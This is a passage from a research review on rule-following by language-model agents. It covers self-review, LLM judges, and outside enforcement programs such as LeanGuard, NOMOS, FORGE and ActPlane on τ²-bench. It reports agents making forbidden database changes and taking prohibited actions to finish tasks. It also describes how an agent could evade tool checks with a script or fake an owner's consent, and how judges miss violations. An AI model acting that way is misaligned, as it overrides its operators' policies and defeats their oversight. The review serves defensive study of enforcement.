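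The improvement was especially large for word limits. Kwon and colleagues point out that models often wrote shorter traces the second time because they were reasoning about the whole conversation, so some may have met the limit without trying. Accuracy rose too, perhaps because the models could build on their earlier work.

### Why models miss their own violations

When no program can check a rule, the model may have to review its own work. Yakovleva and colleagues used their online editing method to train Qwen3-32B to draft a response, review the draft against a rule, and revise it if necessary. During training, the editor also corrected reviews that had missed a violation. The trained model completed this procedure in 92% of responses, while the untrained model never did when asked to.

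The test used rules from IFEval, which apply to the final response. When a prompt had a single rule of a kind used in training, compliance rose from 85% without the training or the procedure to 96% with both. When the single rule was of another kind, compliance fell from 93% to 91%, so the model had not learned a general ability to check its work.

The trained model was clearly worse at detecting broken rules than at fixing them. It wrote 631 first drafts that broke a rule, and it flagged and revised only 18% of them. 62% of those revisions worked, so it repaired about 70 drafts. If every revision had worked, it would have repaired about 114. If it had revised every faulty draft with the same 62% success rate, it would have repaired about 391, though the drafts it missed might have been harder to fix.

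Rule violations are difficult to detect for several reasons. The model has to check the whole text to find one forbidden word, even though it only has to replace that word to fix the mistake. A forbidden word also doesn't lead to an impossible result that prompts the model to look for the cause, as a mistake in arithmetic may. The model is also reviewing its own draft, so if it misunderstood the rule the first time, it will probably misunderstand it again.

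Separate reviewers can miss violations too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) examines 2,160 simulated conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow a written policy. In a sample of 120, human annotators identified 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify. Judges based on GPT-4.1-mini approved 10 or 11 of these 11, whether or not they had the policy. The strongest judge approved six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

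A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the agent had changed the database with whether the task called for a change. This perfect score overstates the program's accuracy, because the program used part of the benchmark's answer key and Im had counted only unexpected changes among the 11. The annotators found 53 conversations in which the agent had wrongly made or withheld a change. The program caught 24 of these, and the GPT-4.1-mini judges caught six to nine.

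### Enforcing a rule outside the model

A model may know a rule, notice that an action would break it, and take the action anyway because it helps to finish the task. Enforcement outside the model does not depend on how the model weighs the two. The model proposes an action, and a separate program decides whether to carry it out. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a system that applies this test:

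$$\text{allow} \iff \text{permitted} \land \text{requirements met} \land \neg\,\text{prohibited} \land \text{no errors in the check}$$

The program could enforce "ask before deleting" by requiring the owner to confirm each deletion. It would look for the confirmation in a record that the model cannot edit, so the model could not get permission by writing that the owner had agreed. In LeanGuard, each confirmation applies to one exact action and works only once.

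Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench. The agents carried out at least 33 actions that LeanGuard's rules prohibited when they ran without it, and none when they ran with it. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn a written policy into rules that an ordinary program could enforce. The share of database changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. The airline agent also made fewer changes overall, 116 instead of 353. On a looser reading of when customers must confirm, the original 66.3% drops to 36.8%.

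Blocking actions usually did not leave more tasks unfinished in the customer-service tests from two papers. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues tested a system called FORGE with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). Reddy, Challaram and Basu added four fixed checks to an airline agent in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026).

| Enforcement and tasks | Models | Success without it | Success with it |
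|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard, all tasks | Five Qwen models | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| FORGE, airline | Three frontier models | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE, retail | Three frontier models | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Four checks, airline | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Four checks, airline | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The small drop with LeanGuard could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini experiment and got similar results, but they did not repeat the one with GPT-5.2.

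Having a program block forbidden changes can improve success, because such a change may ruin a task without causing an error message. Such silent mistakes accounted for 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with GPT-4o-mini. When the program refuses a change, the agent can still try something else. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, while the increase on the other 24 was too small to distinguish from chance.

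A badly written rule can do harm because the program will enforce it anyway. In an early version of the rules for NOMOS, "authenticate the user before any action" also blocked the tools that the agent needed for authentication. One of the four checks that Reddy and colleagues used was right only 5% of the time when it blocked an action. In another benchmark, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but not to change it. Attacks mostly failed, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

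If a language model replaces the program, detecting violations becomes a problem again. Im tested model-based checks before each database change and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. One likely reason is that the checking model received a summary that omitted facts such as the order's status, which led it to reject valid requests. Some versions of the check also let a change go ahead after the model objected.

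Palumbo and colleagues also tested required approvals in a system of AI agents that assess links between drugs and health outcomes. The agents needed a supervisor's approval before searching a database of drug labels. They broke this rule in all 15 runs without enforcement and followed it in all 15 runs with FORGE. With FORGE, they still gave the right answer every time, but the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59. The agents obtained approval by calling a tool, so the test shows that a program can make agents request approval, but not that a supervisor would refuse a bad request.

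Outside enforcement would have stopped every use of the forbidden tool in PropensityBench, no matter how urgent the messages were, but it would not have given those agents a permitted way to finish the task.

### Process rules that outside checks cannot enforce

A program can enforce a rule only if it can observe whether an action breaks it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 software projects provide for AI agents. It found that a program watching the agent's actions could not check the 17% of rules that concerned reasoning, communication or output style, such as "Always explain your reasoning before changes". Another 38% required inspecting the contents of files. The remaining 45% concerned single events or the order of events, such as running the tests before saving a change to the project's history.

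A check on tool calls can miss even observable actions. An agent might write a script that performs a forbidden action and then run it with a permitted tool. ActPlane therefore monitors activity in the operating system.

A program that blocks actions can't enforce a rule like "Check each assumption before you use it", because the rule doesn't require any particular action. In some cases, a developer can replace a rule about thinking with one about acting. For example, one of the checks that Reddy and colleagues used requires an agent to read a record before changing it. The program can guarantee that the agent opened the record, though the agent could still ignore what it read.

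Rules about the form of a trace are easier to enforce, because whoever runs the model can use software to block lower-case letters or end the trace at a word limit. Doing so may still make the answer worse, and it cannot ensure that the model reasons well.

### Testing whether a remedy works on hard problems

A remedy can improve average compliance without helping on hard problems. Suppose an experimenter tries two remedies for the same rule and gets these results:

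| Remedy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average | Fall from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |
| Remedy A | 98% | 72% | 40% | 70% | 58 points |
| Remedy B | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |

The averages are equal, but only remedy B helps on the hard problems. The experimenter should therefore report the slope, meaning how quickly compliance changes with difficulty, as well as the average. A suitable test would have five steps:

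1. Choose a task that can become harder without a change in its subject or the form of the answer, as with the spirals that had more turns. Prepare at least four levels of difficulty.
2. Run the model several times on each problem without the rule. Its failure rate measures difficulty, and the traces show how often it satisfies the rule by accident.
3. Add the same rules to the problems at every level, so that one level does not get an easier set of rules.
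4. Measure accuracy and compliance, both for the whole output and, where possible, for each sentence or action.
5. Compare the levels again using outputs of similar length.

One way to estimate the slope is to fit the equation

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta d + \gamma L$$

where $P$ is the probability that an output follows the rule, $d$ is the difficulty of the problem, $L$ is the length of the text to which the rule applies, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are numbers estimated from the data. The slope is $\beta$, and a negative value means that compliance falls as problems get harder.

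The experimenter should fit the equation both with and without the length term. Without it, $\beta$ describes the total fall in compliance that users will experience, including any effect of longer traces, while adding the term gives an estimate of the fall among traces of the same length. Hard problems with short traces may be unusual, so compliance per sentence is a useful check.

The test also needs many problems. If compliance is around 50%, an experimenter needs about 400 problems at each of two levels to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. MathIF has 420 items, so dividing one model's outputs by source and by the paper's six length groups would leave an average of only 14 in each combination. Running the same problem repeatedly gives a better estimate for that problem but does not replace testing more problems.

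Safety rules that must almost never fail need large tests, especially on the hardest problems. Even if a model follows such a rule in all 300 of 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.
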